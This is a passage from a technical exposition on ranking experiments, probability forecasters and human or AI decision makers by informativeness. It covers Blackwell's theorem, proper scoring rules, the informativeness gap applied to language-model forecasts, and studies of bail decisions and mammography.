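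This agent wouldn't notice the problem. If we calculate the payoffs using the agent's own beliefs, the more informative experiment is worth about 1.46 and the other about 0.83. Whitmeyer proves that distortions that rescale and shift the posterior by fixed amounts, as this one does, always make more information look better to the agent. So an agent's belief that extra data would help is poor evidence that the data would actually help.

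The main theorem covers every rule that replaces the correct posterior with some fixed function of it. A rule is "strictly Blackwell monotone" if a more informative experiment never lowers the agent's true expected payoff in any problem and always raises it in at least one. Bayes' rule is the only rule in this class that meets this condition, so standard models of conservatism and confirmation bias all fail it. Without the requirement that more information must sometimes help, there is one kind of exception when there are two states. An agent can never hold a belief below some level $c$ or above some level $d$, and update correctly in between. This agent wastes some information but is never harmed by it. With three or more states, the only continuous alternative to Bayes' rule is to hold the same belief whatever the evidence.

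Whitmeyer constructs a strictly Blackwell monotone rule outside this class, in which the limits on extreme beliefs loosen as the experiment becomes more informative. But under this rule, the agent's response to a signal also depends on the other signals the experiment could have produced. The agent can therefore draw different conclusions from the same signal in two experiments, even if the signal has the same probability in each state in both.

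Yang and Yang (2026), in *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling*, study agents that don't use Bayes' rule. They find that garbling can still match a ranking by value for some other class of payoff functions only if the agents' updating rule is "divisible", meaning that it amounts to Bayes' rule after a continuous and reversible relabelling of beliefs.

The same reasoning applies to agents who hold the right posterior but choose badly. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) shows that more informative data can never hurt if and only if the rule's expected loss at each correct posterior is a concave function of that posterior. In the clinic where a miss costs 1 and a false alarm 5, the best rule has loss $\min(p,\,5(1-p))$, which is concave. If a doctor instead treats above 60%, the loss jumps from 0.6 to 2 at that threshold, so better data can hurt by moving patients across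 it.

Uncertainty about who will decide can restore the guarantee. Suppose the doctors' cut-offs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the data contain no information about which doctor will be on duty. At posterior $p$, a share $p$ of doctors will treat, so the average loss is $5p(1-p) + p(1-p) = 6p(1-p)$. This loss is concave in $p$, so better data can't increase the average loss, even though better data can harm the patients of almost any particular doctor.

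### Calibrated forecasters

Many AI systems report a probability, and their users act as if it were correct. If the forecasts are calibrated, so that events forecast at 30% happen 30% of the time, these users choose the best action given the information in the forecasts, and Blackwell's theorem applies again.

In *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) describe each weather forecaster by how often the forecaster announces each probability and how often rain follows it. One calibrated forecaster is "at least as refined" as another if we can turn the first one's forecasts into the second's by adding noise while keeping them calibrated. They proved that this is the same as Blackwell's relation between experiments. The most refined forecaster always announces 0 or 1 and is always right. The least refined announces the long-run frequency of rain every day, which is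 perfectly calibrated but tells us nothing beyond that frequency. Some procedures even guarantee long-run calibration on any sequence of days without any knowledge of the weather.

To check refinement, let $F(p)$ be the share of forecasts at or below $p$, and add up $F$ from 0 to $t$:

$$S(t) = \int_0^t F(p)\,dp = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(t-p,\,0)\big].$$

A calibrated forecaster X is at least as refined as a calibrated forecaster Y exactly when $S_X(t) \ge S_Y(t)$ for every $t$ between 0 and 1. This is the test by cut-offs from the previous section, because $S(t)$ is the average benefit of being able to turn down a bet whenever its probability of success is below $t$.

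Combining calibrated forecasts can produce one that is not calibrated. DeGroot and Fienberg consider the average of a perfect forecaster's predictions and those of a forecaster who always gives the base rate. If it rains on half of all days, the average is 75% on every wet day and 25% on every dry one. Someone who knows this record can predict the weather perfectly from the averages, but someone who takes them at face value and acts only when the chance of rain is above 80% will never act.

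For forecasters who aren't calibrated, we have to distinguish what a knowledgeable user could do with the forecasts from what a trusting user will do. Blackwell's relation covers only what the knowledgeable user could do. Scores such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, mix the two. Let $\kappa(p)$ be the true frequency of the event when the forecast is $p$. The Brier score is then the average of $(p-\kappa(p))^2$, which measures miscalibration, plus the average of $\kappa(p)(1-\kappa(p))$, which measures the uncertainty that would remain after recalibration. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. DeGroot and Fienberg proved that every proper scoring rule splits in this way.

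### Scores as mixtures of cut-off problems

Each proper score is also a weighted average over decision problems. Consider someone who acts when the forecast exceeds a cut-off $\theta$. Acting needlessly costs $\theta$, and failing to act when the event happens costs $1-\theta$, which makes $\theta$ the right cut-off for anyone who trusts the forecast. For a forecast $p$ and an outcome $y$ (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), the loss is

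$$S_\theta(p,y) = \begin{cases}\theta & \text{if } y=0 \text{ and } p>\theta,\\ 1-\theta & \text{if } y=1 \text{ and } p\le\theta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Under mild conditions, every proper scoring rule, written as a loss, has the form

$$S(p,y) = \int_0^1 S_\theta(p,y)\,dH(\theta),$$

where $H$ gives a non-negative weight to each cut-off. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, credit this result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) and Schervish (1989), and extend it to forecasts of other quantities. The Brier score gives every cut-off the same weight, 2. If the event doesn't happen, for example, the loss is $\int_0^p 2\theta\,d\theta = p^2$. The logarithmic score has weight $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$, which is far greater near 0 and 1. Counting errors at a threshold of one half puts all the weight on a single cut-off.

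So the ranking of two forecasters can reverse from one score to another. Suppose that half of the patients are sick, as before, and that system A reports a 95% chance of disease after an alarm and 5% after silence, when the correct figures are 69% and 14%. The table compares this overconfident version of A with calibrated versions of A and C, and with a forecast of 1/2 for every patient.

| | A, calibrated | A, overconfident | C, calibrated | Always 1/2 |
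|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at cut-off 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.065 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Loss at cut-off 0.3 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Loss at cut-off 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.175 | 0.250 |
| Loss at cut-off 0.8 | 0.100 | 0.170 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Loss at cut-off 0.9 | 0.050 | 0.185 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Brier score | 0.1813 | 0.2275 | 0.2273 | 0.2500 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.545 | 0.787 | 0.647 | 0.693 |

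Overconfident A makes fewer errors than C at a threshold of one half (25% against 35%). They practically tie on the Brier score, but on the logarithmic score overconfident A is much worse than C, and even worse than reporting 1/2 every time. A trusting user should prefer overconfident A to C for cut-offs between 1/7 and 9/13, but not for cut-offs between 5% and 1/7 or between 9/13 and 95%. Calibrated A is at least as good as the other three at every cut-off, so it does at least as well on every proper score.

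Ehm and colleagues propose plotting the average loss against the cut-off, in what they call a Murphy diagram. If one forecaster's curve is nowhere above another's, that forecaster is at least as good on every proper score and in every two-state decision problem where users trust the forecasts. The paper adds confidence bands for the difference between the curves, because curves estimated from data may cross by chance.

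Real curves often cross. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) compares solar flare forecasts from two systems, MCSTAT and ASSA, and finds that either can score better, depending on the weights in the scoring rule. A curve can also show a problem at a single cut-off. In *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023), the curve for official thunderstorm forecasts one day ahead has a spike at 28%, which an average over all cut-offs would hide from the people it affects.

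### The informativeness gap

When two Murphy curves cross, neither forecaster is better in every problem, but it may matter a lot by how much each can win. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, measure this for forecasts of events with two outcomes. Their "informativeness gap" of X over Y is the largest advantage in expected payoff that X gives over Y in any decision problem, when users take both forecasts at face value:

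$$G(X,Y) = \sup_{|u(a,1)-u(a,0)|\le 1}\big(\text{payoff with } X - \text{payoff with } Y\big).$$

Some bound is necessary because payoffs could otherwise be scaled up at will. Here, the payoff $u(a,y)$ of any single action can differ by at most 1 between the two outcomes. This bound doesn't change which forecasters dominate. If X and Y are calibrated, $G(Y,X)=0$ exactly when X dominates Y in Blackwell's sense. The gap depends on the order of the forecasters, and when neither dominates, both $G(X,Y)$ and $G(Y,X)$ are positive.

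For calibrated forecasts, the gap is

$$G(X,Y) = 2\max_{t}\big[S_X(t)-S_Y(t)\big],$$

with $S$ as defined above. To see why, recall that the best expected payoff is a convex function of the probability. The bound limits its slope to between −1 and 1. Among such functions, the largest advantage occurs when the slope jumps from −1 to 1 at a single point $t$, which gives $|p-t|$. This is the value of a choice between two bets, one paying $y-t$ and the other $t-y$. Its average is the base rate minus $t$, plus $2S(t)$. The base rate and $t$ are the same for both forecasters, which leaves twice the difference in $S$.

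We can now compare systems A and B. A's calibrated forecasts are 1/7 (35% of the time) and 9/13 (65%), and B's are 4/13 (65%) and 6/7 (35%). A's greatest advantage is at $t = 4/13$:

$$S_A - S_B = 0.35\left(\tfrac{4}{13}-\tfrac17\right) - 0 = \tfrac{3}{52}.$$

B's greatest advantage is at $t = 9/13$:

$$S_B - S_A = 0.65\left(\tfrac{9}{13}-\tfrac{4}{13}\right) - 0.35\left(\tfrac{9}{13}-\tfrac17\right) = \tfrac14-\tfrac{5}{26} = \tfrac{3}{52}.$$

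The gap is therefore 3/26, or about 0.115, in each direction. A wins by this much when a miss is 9/4 times as bad as a false alarm, and B when a false alarm is 9/4 times as bad as a miss. C has a gap of 0 over both systems, while A's gap over C is 0.133 and B's is 0.155. (Le Cam's deficiency, a related and older measure, asks how closely one experiment can be made to imitate another.)

For miscalibrated forecasts, Feng and colleagues replace $S(t)$ in the formula with

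$$S(t) + \int_0^t \big(p-\kappa(p)\big)\,f(p)\,dp,$$

where $f$ is the distribution of forecasts. The extra term corrects the payoff from betting against the event whenever the forecast is $t$ or less. If the event happens more often than those forecasts imply, the bet does worse than expected and the term is negative. The corrected function equals a quantity that is the same for both forecasters minus the height of the Murphy curve, so the gap is simply twice the largest vertical distance by which X's curve lies below Y's.

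For example, overconfident A still has a gap of 0.133 over C, but C now has a gap of 0.335 over overconfident A. C's advantage is greatest for a user whose cut-off is just below 95%. That user acts on every alarm from overconfident A but shouldn't act on any of them.

Two existing measures of miscalibration are special cases. U-calibration is the gap of a constant forecast, equal to the base rate, over the forecaster. It is zero if no trusting user would do better by ignoring the forecasts. Calibration decision loss is the gap of a recalibrated version, which reports $\kappa(p)$ in place of $p$, over the original. (The papers that introduced these measures bounded payoffs between 0 and 1, a slightly stricter condition.) Both measures equal 0.335 for overconfident A. Neither shows whether to replace A with C, because they compare a forecaster only with a constant forecast or with a corrected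 version of itself.

Expected calibration error, a more common measure, is the average distance between $p$ and $\kappa(p)$, which is 0.20 here. Calibration decision loss is at most twice this error. More generally, the gap between two forecasters is at most the gap we would calculate by treating both as calibrated, plus their calibration errors.

A small change in the forecasts can produce a large gap. Feng and colleagues compare a calibrated forecaster who always says 50% with one who says slightly more than 50% when the event will not happen and slightly less when it will. Someone with a cut-off of exactly 50% is right half the time with the first forecaster and always wrong with the second. The gap is at least 1/2, however close the second forecaster's numbers are to 50%. They prove that any measure that is small only when the gap is small, and large only when the gap is large, must also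 have such jumps.

### The rain example

Feng and colleagues use a weather example to show that miscalibration matters less for some forecasts than for others. It rains on half of all days, and a calibrated but useless predictor always forecasts a 50% chance of rain. A more informative predictor forecasts 100% on 99% of rainy days and 0% on 99% of dry days. On the remaining 1% of days it forecasts 49% or 51%, and these forecasts are slightly wrong, because it rains on 51% of the days with a 49% forecast and on 49% of the days with a 51% forecast.

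This miscalibrated predictor is at least as good as the constant one in every decision problem. Someone with a cut-off of 30% who hears "50%" every day always takes precautions, at an average loss of $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$. With the miscalibrated predictor, that person takes needless precautions on only 1% of dry days, and the average loss falls to 0.0015. The miscalibration affects only people with cut-offs between 49% and 51%, who lose 0.00255, compared with about 0.25 under the constant predictor.

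Their other predictor gives a 99% chance of rain whenever it is going to rain and 1% whenever it isn't. They write that it does worse than the constant forecast in some problems, but by their own formula the constant forecast's gap over it is zero. Users whose cut-off is between 1% and 99% never make a mistake, and users whose cut-off is outside that range do the same thing every day, as they would with the constant forecast. The predictor also does at least as well as the constant forecast when there are more than two actions. On a dry day, the action that is best at 1% is at least as good as the one that is best at 50%, and on a rainy day, so is the action that is best at 99%. This predictor is underconfident, and as we saw with underreaction, that kind of mistake can't make a signal worse than no signal.

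Reversing the error gives a predictor that does fail. Suppose it says 100% and 0% equally often, and is right 99% of the time. Someone whose cut-off is 99.5% should ignore it, because even a forecast of 100% leaves only a 99% chance of rain. If they trust it they lose 0.005 on average, twice the 0.0025 they would lose with the constant forecast. It is a far better source of information than the constant forecast, and most users should still prefer it, but it isn't safe to offer to everyone without a warning. (Someone who would let a forecaster's probabilities settle every decision is said to "totally trust" it.)

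### Language models as forecasters

Feng and colleagues measured the gap for four language models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen-Plus. Each model gave probabilities for ten kinds of event. Two were rain on one day and rain on two days running, for which the models were given only temperature, humidity, wind speed, cloud cover and pressure. The other eight were whether Bitcoin's closing price would rise by at least a given amount, from \$100 to \$3,000 or from 0.5% to 4%. The price data covered about 400 days, from October 2024 to November 2025.

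Comparing the four models on ten events gives 60 pairs. Few of these pairs could be ranked exactly, which requires a gap of zero in one direction. But in more than 80% of the 60, at least one of the two gaps was no more than 0.05, so choosing one of the models over the other would lose little in any problem. In essentially all pairs, at least one gap was no more than 0.1. In nearly 60% of pairs, the gap in the other direction was above 0.1, so the choice between the models mattered.

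Two of the pairs show what the gap adds to ordinary scores. For every measure except the gaps, lower is better.

| Event | Model | Brier score | Expected calibration error | Gap over the other model | Cut-off where the gap is largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain on one day | Gemini | 0.232 | 0.365 | 0.215 | 0.65 |
| Rain on one day | Qwen | 0.252 | 0.358 | 0.082 | 0.23 |
| Bitcoin up \$100 or more | Gemini | 0.284 | 0.168 | 0.118 | 0.667 |
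| Bitcoin up \$100 or more | GPT-4o mini | 0.283 | 0.164 | 0.042 | 0.367 |

Gemini has the better Brier score on rain, while Qwen has the better calibration error. On Bitcoin, the two models nearly tie on both measures. Feng and colleagues prefer Gemini in both cases, because the most it can outperform Qwen by on any decision problem is greater than the most Qwen can outperform it by. This is a sensible choice for a provider who knows nothing about its users, but someone who takes an umbrella once the chance of rain reaches 23% would still do better with Qwen.

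One model can also outscore another without either being worth using. Always forecasting 50% gives a Brier score of exactly 0.25, which is better than both models' scores on Bitcoin and slightly better than Qwen's on rain. U-calibration would be more useful for deciding whether to consult a model at all.

The smaller gaps may be partly noise. The formula uses the cut-off where the difference is largest, so even two equally good forecasters will usually show a positive gap in a finite sample. Feng and colleagues prove that the number of records needed for an error of at most $\varepsilon$ grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$. With about 400 days of prices, errors of a few hundredths, such as the gap of 0.042, would be unsurprising.

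They also tested six standard recalibration methods, fitting each on 45% of the data and testing it on the rest. The methods are meant to reduce calibration error, but they often made the forecasts worse for some users. Temperature scaling multiplies all of a model's log-odds by a single factor. In nearly half of the cases, the original forecasts had a gap of more than 0.05 over the ones it adjusted. For histogram binning, which groups similar forecasts and replaces each group with its observed frequency, the figure was about 30%. A method that combines scaling with binning did best. Penalizing the gap during fitting reduced the harm, most clearly for temperature scaling.

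## Ranking humans and AI systems from their recorded decisions

A hospital's records usually show which patients a doctor treated and which of them turned out to be sick, but not what she saw in the scan or how likely she thought disease was. We therefore can't check whether her information is a garbling of an AI system's. In *Comparison of Decisions under Unknown Experiments*, Caplin and Martin (2021) study what we can conclude from the decisions alone. They consider every experiment that could have produced each of two sets of decisions, and ask when every experiment for the first set is worth more than every experiment for the second.

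Even this requires records that match each action to the true state. We learn much less if we only know how often the doctor treats. *Revealed Information* (Doval, Eilat and colleagues, 2024) characterizes which action frequencies are consistent with a given prior and given payoffs. Suppose half of the patients are sick and treatment is worthwhile only when the probability of disease is above 5/6. If the doctor uses her information well, her posterior probability of disease must average at least 5/6 among the patients she treats. It averages 1/2 among all patients, so she can treat at most 60% of them. If she treats 70%, she is making mistakes or has other payoffs. If she treats 50%, she might be right about every patient, or wrong about one in six of those she treats.

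### Payoffs that fit the choices

Let $P(a,s)$ be the share of cases in which the agent chose action $a$ and the state was $s$. The evaluator doesn't know the payoffs, but assumes that the agent made the best use of whatever it knew. The agent then couldn't have gained by switching to some other action $b$ every time it chose $a$:

$$\sum_s P(a,s)\,u(a,s) \;\ge\; \sum_s P(a,s)\,u(b,s) \quad\text{for all } a, b.$$

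In an earlier working paper, *Framing, Information, and Welfare* (2020), Caplin and Martin prove that this condition is also sufficient. Any payoffs that satisfy it, with at least one strict inequality, explain the decisions for some experiment. The simplest such experiment has one signal for each action, and every other experiment that fits is at least as informative.

For given payoffs, all of these experiments have the same value, because the average payoff $\sum P(a,s)\,u(a,s)$ depends only on how often the agent took each action in each state. Only the payoffs are unknown, so one set of decisions ranks above another if its average payoff is at least as high for every payoff table that satisfies the inequalities for both sets.

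In Caplin and Martin's example, employees choose between a cheap health plan and a premium one. Half of the time, the premium plan offers better access to doctors. With the normal description of the plans, employees choose the premium plan 80% of the time when it has better access and 20% of the time when it doesn't. With a description in plain language, they choose it 30% and 10% of the time. Let $v_1$ be the premium plan's advantage over the cheap one when it has better access, and $v_0$ its advantage otherwise, which may be negative. The choices under the normal description imply

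$$0.4v_1 + 0.1v_0 \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -0.1v_1 - 0.4v_0 \ge 0,$$

since employees would otherwise do better to switch plans. The normal description's lead in average payoff is

$$0.25v_1 + 0.05v_0 = \tfrac{19}{30}\,(0.4v_1 + 0.1v_0) + \tfrac{1}{30}\,(-0.1v_1 - 0.4v_0),$$

which can't be negative. Employees therefore choose better with the normal description, whatever they care about. An evaluator who assumed that the cheap plan was always the right choice would have drawn the opposite conclusion.

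The weights 19/30 and 1/30 are the fractions of choices to switch. If we start with the normal choices and randomly switch 19/30 of the premium choices to the cheap plan and 1/30 of the cheap choices to the premium plan, we reproduce the plain-language choices. This is a garbling, which can't help someone who already chooses well. In general, one set of decisions ranks above another exactly when we can write its lead as a sum of the losses that switching would cause, with non-negative weights. A linear programme can find the weights if they exist.

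Such weights exist whenever there is a garbling, but they can also exist without one. Suppose two agents have to name one of three states and are paid only for a correct answer. The first is right 100%, 55% and 55% of the time in the three states, and the second is right half the time in each. The first agent's decisions are better for all payoffs that fit the data. However, when the second agent names state 2, it has ruled out state 3, which the first agent can never do without also ruling out state 2. The second would therefore be better at some other task. In Caplin and Martin's simulations of this three-state problem, about 65% of the random pairs that were consistent with optimal choice could be ranked this way although neither was a garbling of the other.

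The test ranks agents on the recorded task, over a family of payoffs that their choices narrow down. Applying it to a doctor and an AI system requires assuming that both have the same payoffs and use their evidence well. The inequalities detect some violations, but a doctor who treats too many patients because she is overconfident can look like one who is very worried about missing a disease. Evaluators who are willing to state the payoffs themselves can use a simpler test that doesn't require either agent to be rational.

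### An expert's decisions and an AI's ROC curve

Suppose we know the true condition of every patient, and an AI system has given each one a score. The score has an ROC curve, which we extend with straight lines to allow for random choice between cut-offs. A doctor's yes-or-no decisions give a single point, defined by her false-alarm rate and detection rate.

If the doctor's point lies on or below the curve, the AI can match her false-alarm rate and detect at least as many sick patients, so it does at least as well at every prior and every pair of losses for false alarms and missed patients. If her point lies above the curve, the doctor does better at some ratio of these losses, given by the slope of a straight line that separates her point from the curve.

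For example, suppose the AI's curve runs through (0.1, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.9), the rates of systems B and A, treated as a strict and a lenient cut-off on one score. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the AI detects 70% of the sick. A doctor with the same false-alarm rate who detects 65% is worse than the AI however bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. One who detects 75% lies above the curve, but if half of the patients are sick, she has a lower loss than the AI only when a false alarm is between 0.75 and 1.5 times as bad as a miss. Outside that range, the AI does better with a stricter or more lenient cut-off.

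This comparison favours the AI in one respect, because it gets the best cut-off for each weighting of false alarms against missed cases, while the doctor's decisions are fixed. If false alarms mattered more, she would presumably treat fewer patients, but the record doesn't show which ones. A doctor below the curve has made worse decisions than the AI could have made, but this doesn't show that she has worse information.

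### Averaging several experts

Studies often compare an AI with a group of experts by averaging the experts' false-alarm and detection rates, which can make the AI look better than experts who each outperform it. Suppose one doctor has a false-alarm rate of 10% and a detection rate of 60%, and another, who treats more readily, has rates of 40% and 90%. An AI detects 55%, 80% and 85% of the sick at false-alarm rates of 10%, 25% and 40%. Each doctor detects 5 percentage points more than the AI at her own false-alarm rate. But the doctors' average is a 75% detection rate at a 25% false-alarm rate, which is 5 points lower than the AI's detection rate there.

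This happens because ROC curves bend downwards, so the average of two points on a curve lies below it. The two doctors may be equally good at telling sick patients from healthy ones and differ only in how readily they treat. Their average describes a department that assigns patients to them at random without changing how readily each treats, and the AI would do better than that department however bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. But with half of the patients sick, the first doctor does better than the AI when a false alarm is between 4/3 and 6 times as bad as a miss, and the second does better when it is between 1/6 and 2/3 times as bad.

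To avoid the error, evaluators can plot each expert separately or ask the experts for graded judgements, which give a whole ROC curve. In a pancreatic cancer study described in OncoDaily's *PANORAMA Study*, 68 radiologists read 391 CT scans. Their pooled area under the ROC curve was 0.88 (95% interval 0.85 to 0.91), compared with 0.92 (0.89 to 0.94) for the AI. At the same false-alarm rate (matched specificity), the AI found 38% more cancers. These figures don't show how many of the radiologists did better than the AI at their own cut-offs.

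### The Dane County bail experiment

In medicine, a later test often shows who was sick, but in many other settings the decision itself determines what we find out. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) studies such a case in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides at a first hearing whether to release an arrested person on a "signature bond", which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail.

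The judge may receive a Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which rates the risks that an arrested person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. The PSA is a points formula based on the person's age and nine facts about their criminal history, and is much simpler than most of what people now call AI. A second formula turns the ratings into a recommendation of a signature bond or cash bail. The researchers had the PSA calculated in every case and chose at random whether the judge would see it. The arrested people didn't know whether the judge had seen it, so the PSA could affect their behavior only through the judge's decision.

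The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests and focuses on new crimes. A decision is a false negative if the judge grants a signature bond and the person commits a new crime. It is a false positive if the judge demands cash bail from someone who would have committed no new crime on a signature bond. Nobody sees what people given cash bail would have done on a signature bond, which is known as the selective labels problem. The number of false positives is therefore unknown, both with the PSA and without it.

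Random assignment makes it possible to estimate the difference in false positives between the two groups. Apart from chance, both groups have the same share of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond. This share consists of the false positives and the "true negatives", the people released on a signature bond who commit no crime. The true negatives are in the records, and if seeing the PSA raises them by one percentage point, it must lower the false positives by one point.

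Slides for a talk under the same title, by Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), give the counts. Without the PSA, 211 of 943 cases were false negatives and 494 were true negatives. With it, the figures were 202 and 503 of 948. From these we can work out how the PSA changed the average loss per case, when a false negative has a loss of 1:

| Loss from a false positive | Change in average loss when the judge sees the PSA | 95% interval |
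|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.012 | −0.055 to 0.031 |
| 1 | −0.017 | −0.090 to 0.055 |
| 5 | −0.044 | −0.292 to 0.203 |

The changes slightly favour the PSA, but each interval includes zero. (The article's own estimates will differ a little, because it puts the rate of new crime at 25% rather than the slides' 28% and adjusts for the characteristics of each case.) Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise find no significant effect on either kind of error, overall or by sex or race. If both kinds of error are weighted equally, the raw counts are compatible with the PSA preventing up to nine errors per hundred cases or causing up to five.

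The experiment had no group in which the PSA decided alone, so the researchers could only put limits on how well it would have done. A rough calculation shows how. Among the cases in which the judge didn't see the PSA, the two disagreed 284 times. In 195 of these, the judge granted a signature bond where the PSA recommended cash bail, and we know what happened next. In the other 89, the judge demanded cash bail where the PSA recommended a bond, and we don't. Suppose that 58 of the 195 committed a new crime, which is the rate among everyone the judge released on a bond. Let $k$ be the number of the 89 who would have done so, and let $\ell$ be the loss from a false positive. Replacing the judge with the PSA would change the total loss by

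$$\ell\,(137 - 89 + k) + (k - 58).$$

If $k$ is 0, the assumption most favourable to the PSA, this is $48\ell - 58$, so the judge is better whenever the cost ratio $\ell$ is above about 1.2. If $k$ is 89, it is $137\ell + 31$, and the judge is better at every cost ratio.

The study's own limits are tighter because they use both randomised groups and the characteristics of each case. Its tests also allow for sampling error. By these tests, the judge alone is preferable to the PSA alone when a false positive is at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. Below that ratio the result is ambiguous, and the PSA alone is not preferable at any ratio from 1/100 to 100. For white arrestees and for female arrestees, the result is ambiguous at every ratio in that range.

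So the evidence against the PSA is strongest for people who consider needless bail worse than a new crime. In the cases where the judge didn't see the PSA's recommendation, the PSA recommended cash bail 36% of the time and the judge demanded it 25% of the time. The study finds that the PSA alone would produce substantially more false positives. The difference in false negatives is generally not significant, so the study doesn't show whether the PSA or the judge does better by the standards of people who consider a new crime worse than needless bail. A result in favour of the PSA by those standards would have been hard to get, because the data can't rule out that the judge was right to demand cash bail from all of the 89.

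Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, to decide each case from the facts that the PSA uses. Its decisions were also harsher than the judge's, with many more false positives. But the judge may also have seen a police affidavit and heard from a defence lawyer about the person's job and family, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the model's judgement and how much from its having less information. More recent models may also decide differently.

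These interim results cover about 40% of the cases in the trial. The score for each decision depends only on what the person would do on a signature bond, not on whether cash bail would have prevented the crime.

### Radiologists with and without AI

Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports a study of 42,236 screening mammograms that gives both error rates for people, AI and a combination of the two:

| Who reads the mammogram | Cancers detected | False-alarm rate |
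|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 46.9% | 2.3% |
| AI alone | 48.6% | 2.2% |
| Two radiologists | 51.7% | 2.3% |
| One radiologist with AI | 60.2% | 4.2% |

The AI does slightly better than one radiologist on both rates, so on these figures it is at least as good at every cost ratio. But together the radiologist and the AI find 60% of the cancers, many more than either finds alone. If the combination recalled every woman whom either of them flagged, then 11.6% of all the cancers were found only by the radiologist and 13.3% only by the AI. If their errors had been independent, they would have found about 73% together, so they probably tend to miss the same cancers.

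If one woman in a hundred has cancer, adding a radiologist to the AI finds about 12 more cancers per 10,000 women but also recalls about 198 more healthy women. This is worthwhile if missing a cancer is at least 17 times as bad as a needless recall. Adding a radiologist also has to be better than lowering the AI's cut-off until it recalls as many healthy women, which might find some of the same cancers for less money.

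### What a weaker expert can add

A doctor can be worse than an AI, no matter how misses are weighed against false alarms, and still improve its decisions. Suppose the AI is system A and the doctor has the same error rates as system C, which A dominates. If their errors are independent given the patient's condition, adding the doctor's opinion lowers the best achievable loss from 0.45 to 0.395 when a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm. The AI's alarms should lead to treatment whatever the doctor thinks, but her opinion matters when the AI raises no alarm. Among those patients, the ones she thinks are ill have a 23% chance of disease, and the others have an 8% chance.

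To find out whether a doctor adds information beyond the AI's score, we can compare patients with the same score. If those she wanted to treat turn out to be sick more often than the others, she knows something the score leaves out.

Yes-or-no records can also hide much of what a person knows. *Revealed Bayesian Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) describes an agent who chooses between two bets on two equally likely states and picks correctly 80% of the time. When the agent can also choose a safe option, it takes the first bet only when that bet is certain to win. If the agent has the same information in both situations, it must be certain of the first state a quarter of the time and on average only 60% sure of it another quarter. With only two options, the agent makes the same bet in both kinds of case, so the record doesn't distinguish them. A doctor's decisions to treat may similarly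 combine obvious cases with borderline ones, and an evaluator who asks only for a yes or no can't tell an AI's user which decisions to trust.

### Why advice may not help

A person who sees an AI's advice has at least as much information as before, so in principle the advice can't make their decisions worse. Whether it improves them depends on how they combine it with their own judgement. Here are the losses for system A and the same doctor under two simple rules, with half of the patients sick:

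| Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Follow the AI | Follow the doctor | Treat if either says so | Treat only if both say so | Best use of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.450 | 0.950 | 0.395 | 1.005 | 0.395 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.335 | 0.265 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.050 | 1.150 | 1.615 | 0.585 | 0.500 |

When the two errors are equally bad, both rules improve on the doctor but do worse than the AI alone. When misses are worse, a doctor who uses the AI only to confirm her own decisions to treat does worse than she would without it. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Multi-agent decision making* about teams of language models, whose votes and debates can never be more informative than the models' combined evidence.

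People may also ignore the advice. In Dane County, the judge disagreed with the PSA in 30% of cases without seeing it and in 24% after seeing it. Seeing the PSA changed some of the judge's decisions, but apparently no more often when the PSA was right than when it was wrong. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that showing the PSA only for people with high ratings on all three risks would reduce errors by about one case in a hundred.

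Advice can also repeat what a person already knows. A judge who has read someone's criminal record may learn little from a score based on that record. If the judge treats the score as independent evidence, it may even do harm, because the judge counts the same facts twice and overreacts. Zhang and colleagues' method for combining models has the same problem. It multiplies the models' probabilities together, so it becomes overconfident when the models have learned from overlapping data.

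In other cases, people gain from the advice but end up no better than the AI. *Clinical Value of AI in Mammogram Assessment* describes radiologists who looked again, a year later, at the cases an AI had flagged. Their accuracy improved slightly, to about the AI's level. They reviewed only flagged cases, so they could not find cancers the AI had missed.

AI advice sometimes helps. According to epocrates's summary of MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening published in January 2026, screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for the standard reading by two radiologists. The false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. The AI-supported radiologists therefore did at least as well however missed cancers are weighed against false alarms, and they had fewer scans to read.

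## Tasks in which states and actions are ordered

Most of the decisions so far have been about whether to treat a patient. In many other tasks, the agent chooses an amount, such as a dose, a price or a sum to invest. A higher signal usually means the agent should choose a larger amount.

Blackwell's relation ignores this kind of order, and it leaves some pairs unranked only because of rather odd problems. The earlier experiment, which gives a positive result 0%, 50% and 100% of the time in three states, failed to dominate a nearly worthless one because of a bet that pays in the first and third states and loses in the second. If the states are mild, moderate and severe illness, few treatments work like that bet. If we leave such problems out, we can rank more pairs.

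### A dosing task

Suppose a patient needs 0, ½, 1 or 1½ tablets of a drug. A dosing system receives a noisy sensor reading and chooses a dose. Its loss is the difference between that dose and the dose the patient needs.

We want higher readings to be evidence of higher needs. The usual way to make this precise is the monotone likelihood ratio property. For any two states, the probability of a signal in the higher state, divided by its probability in the lower state, must never fall as the signal rises. For signals $x' < x''$ and states $s' < s''$,

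$$P(x''\mid s'')\,P(x'\mid s') \;\ge\; P(x'\mid s'')\,P(x''\mid s').$$

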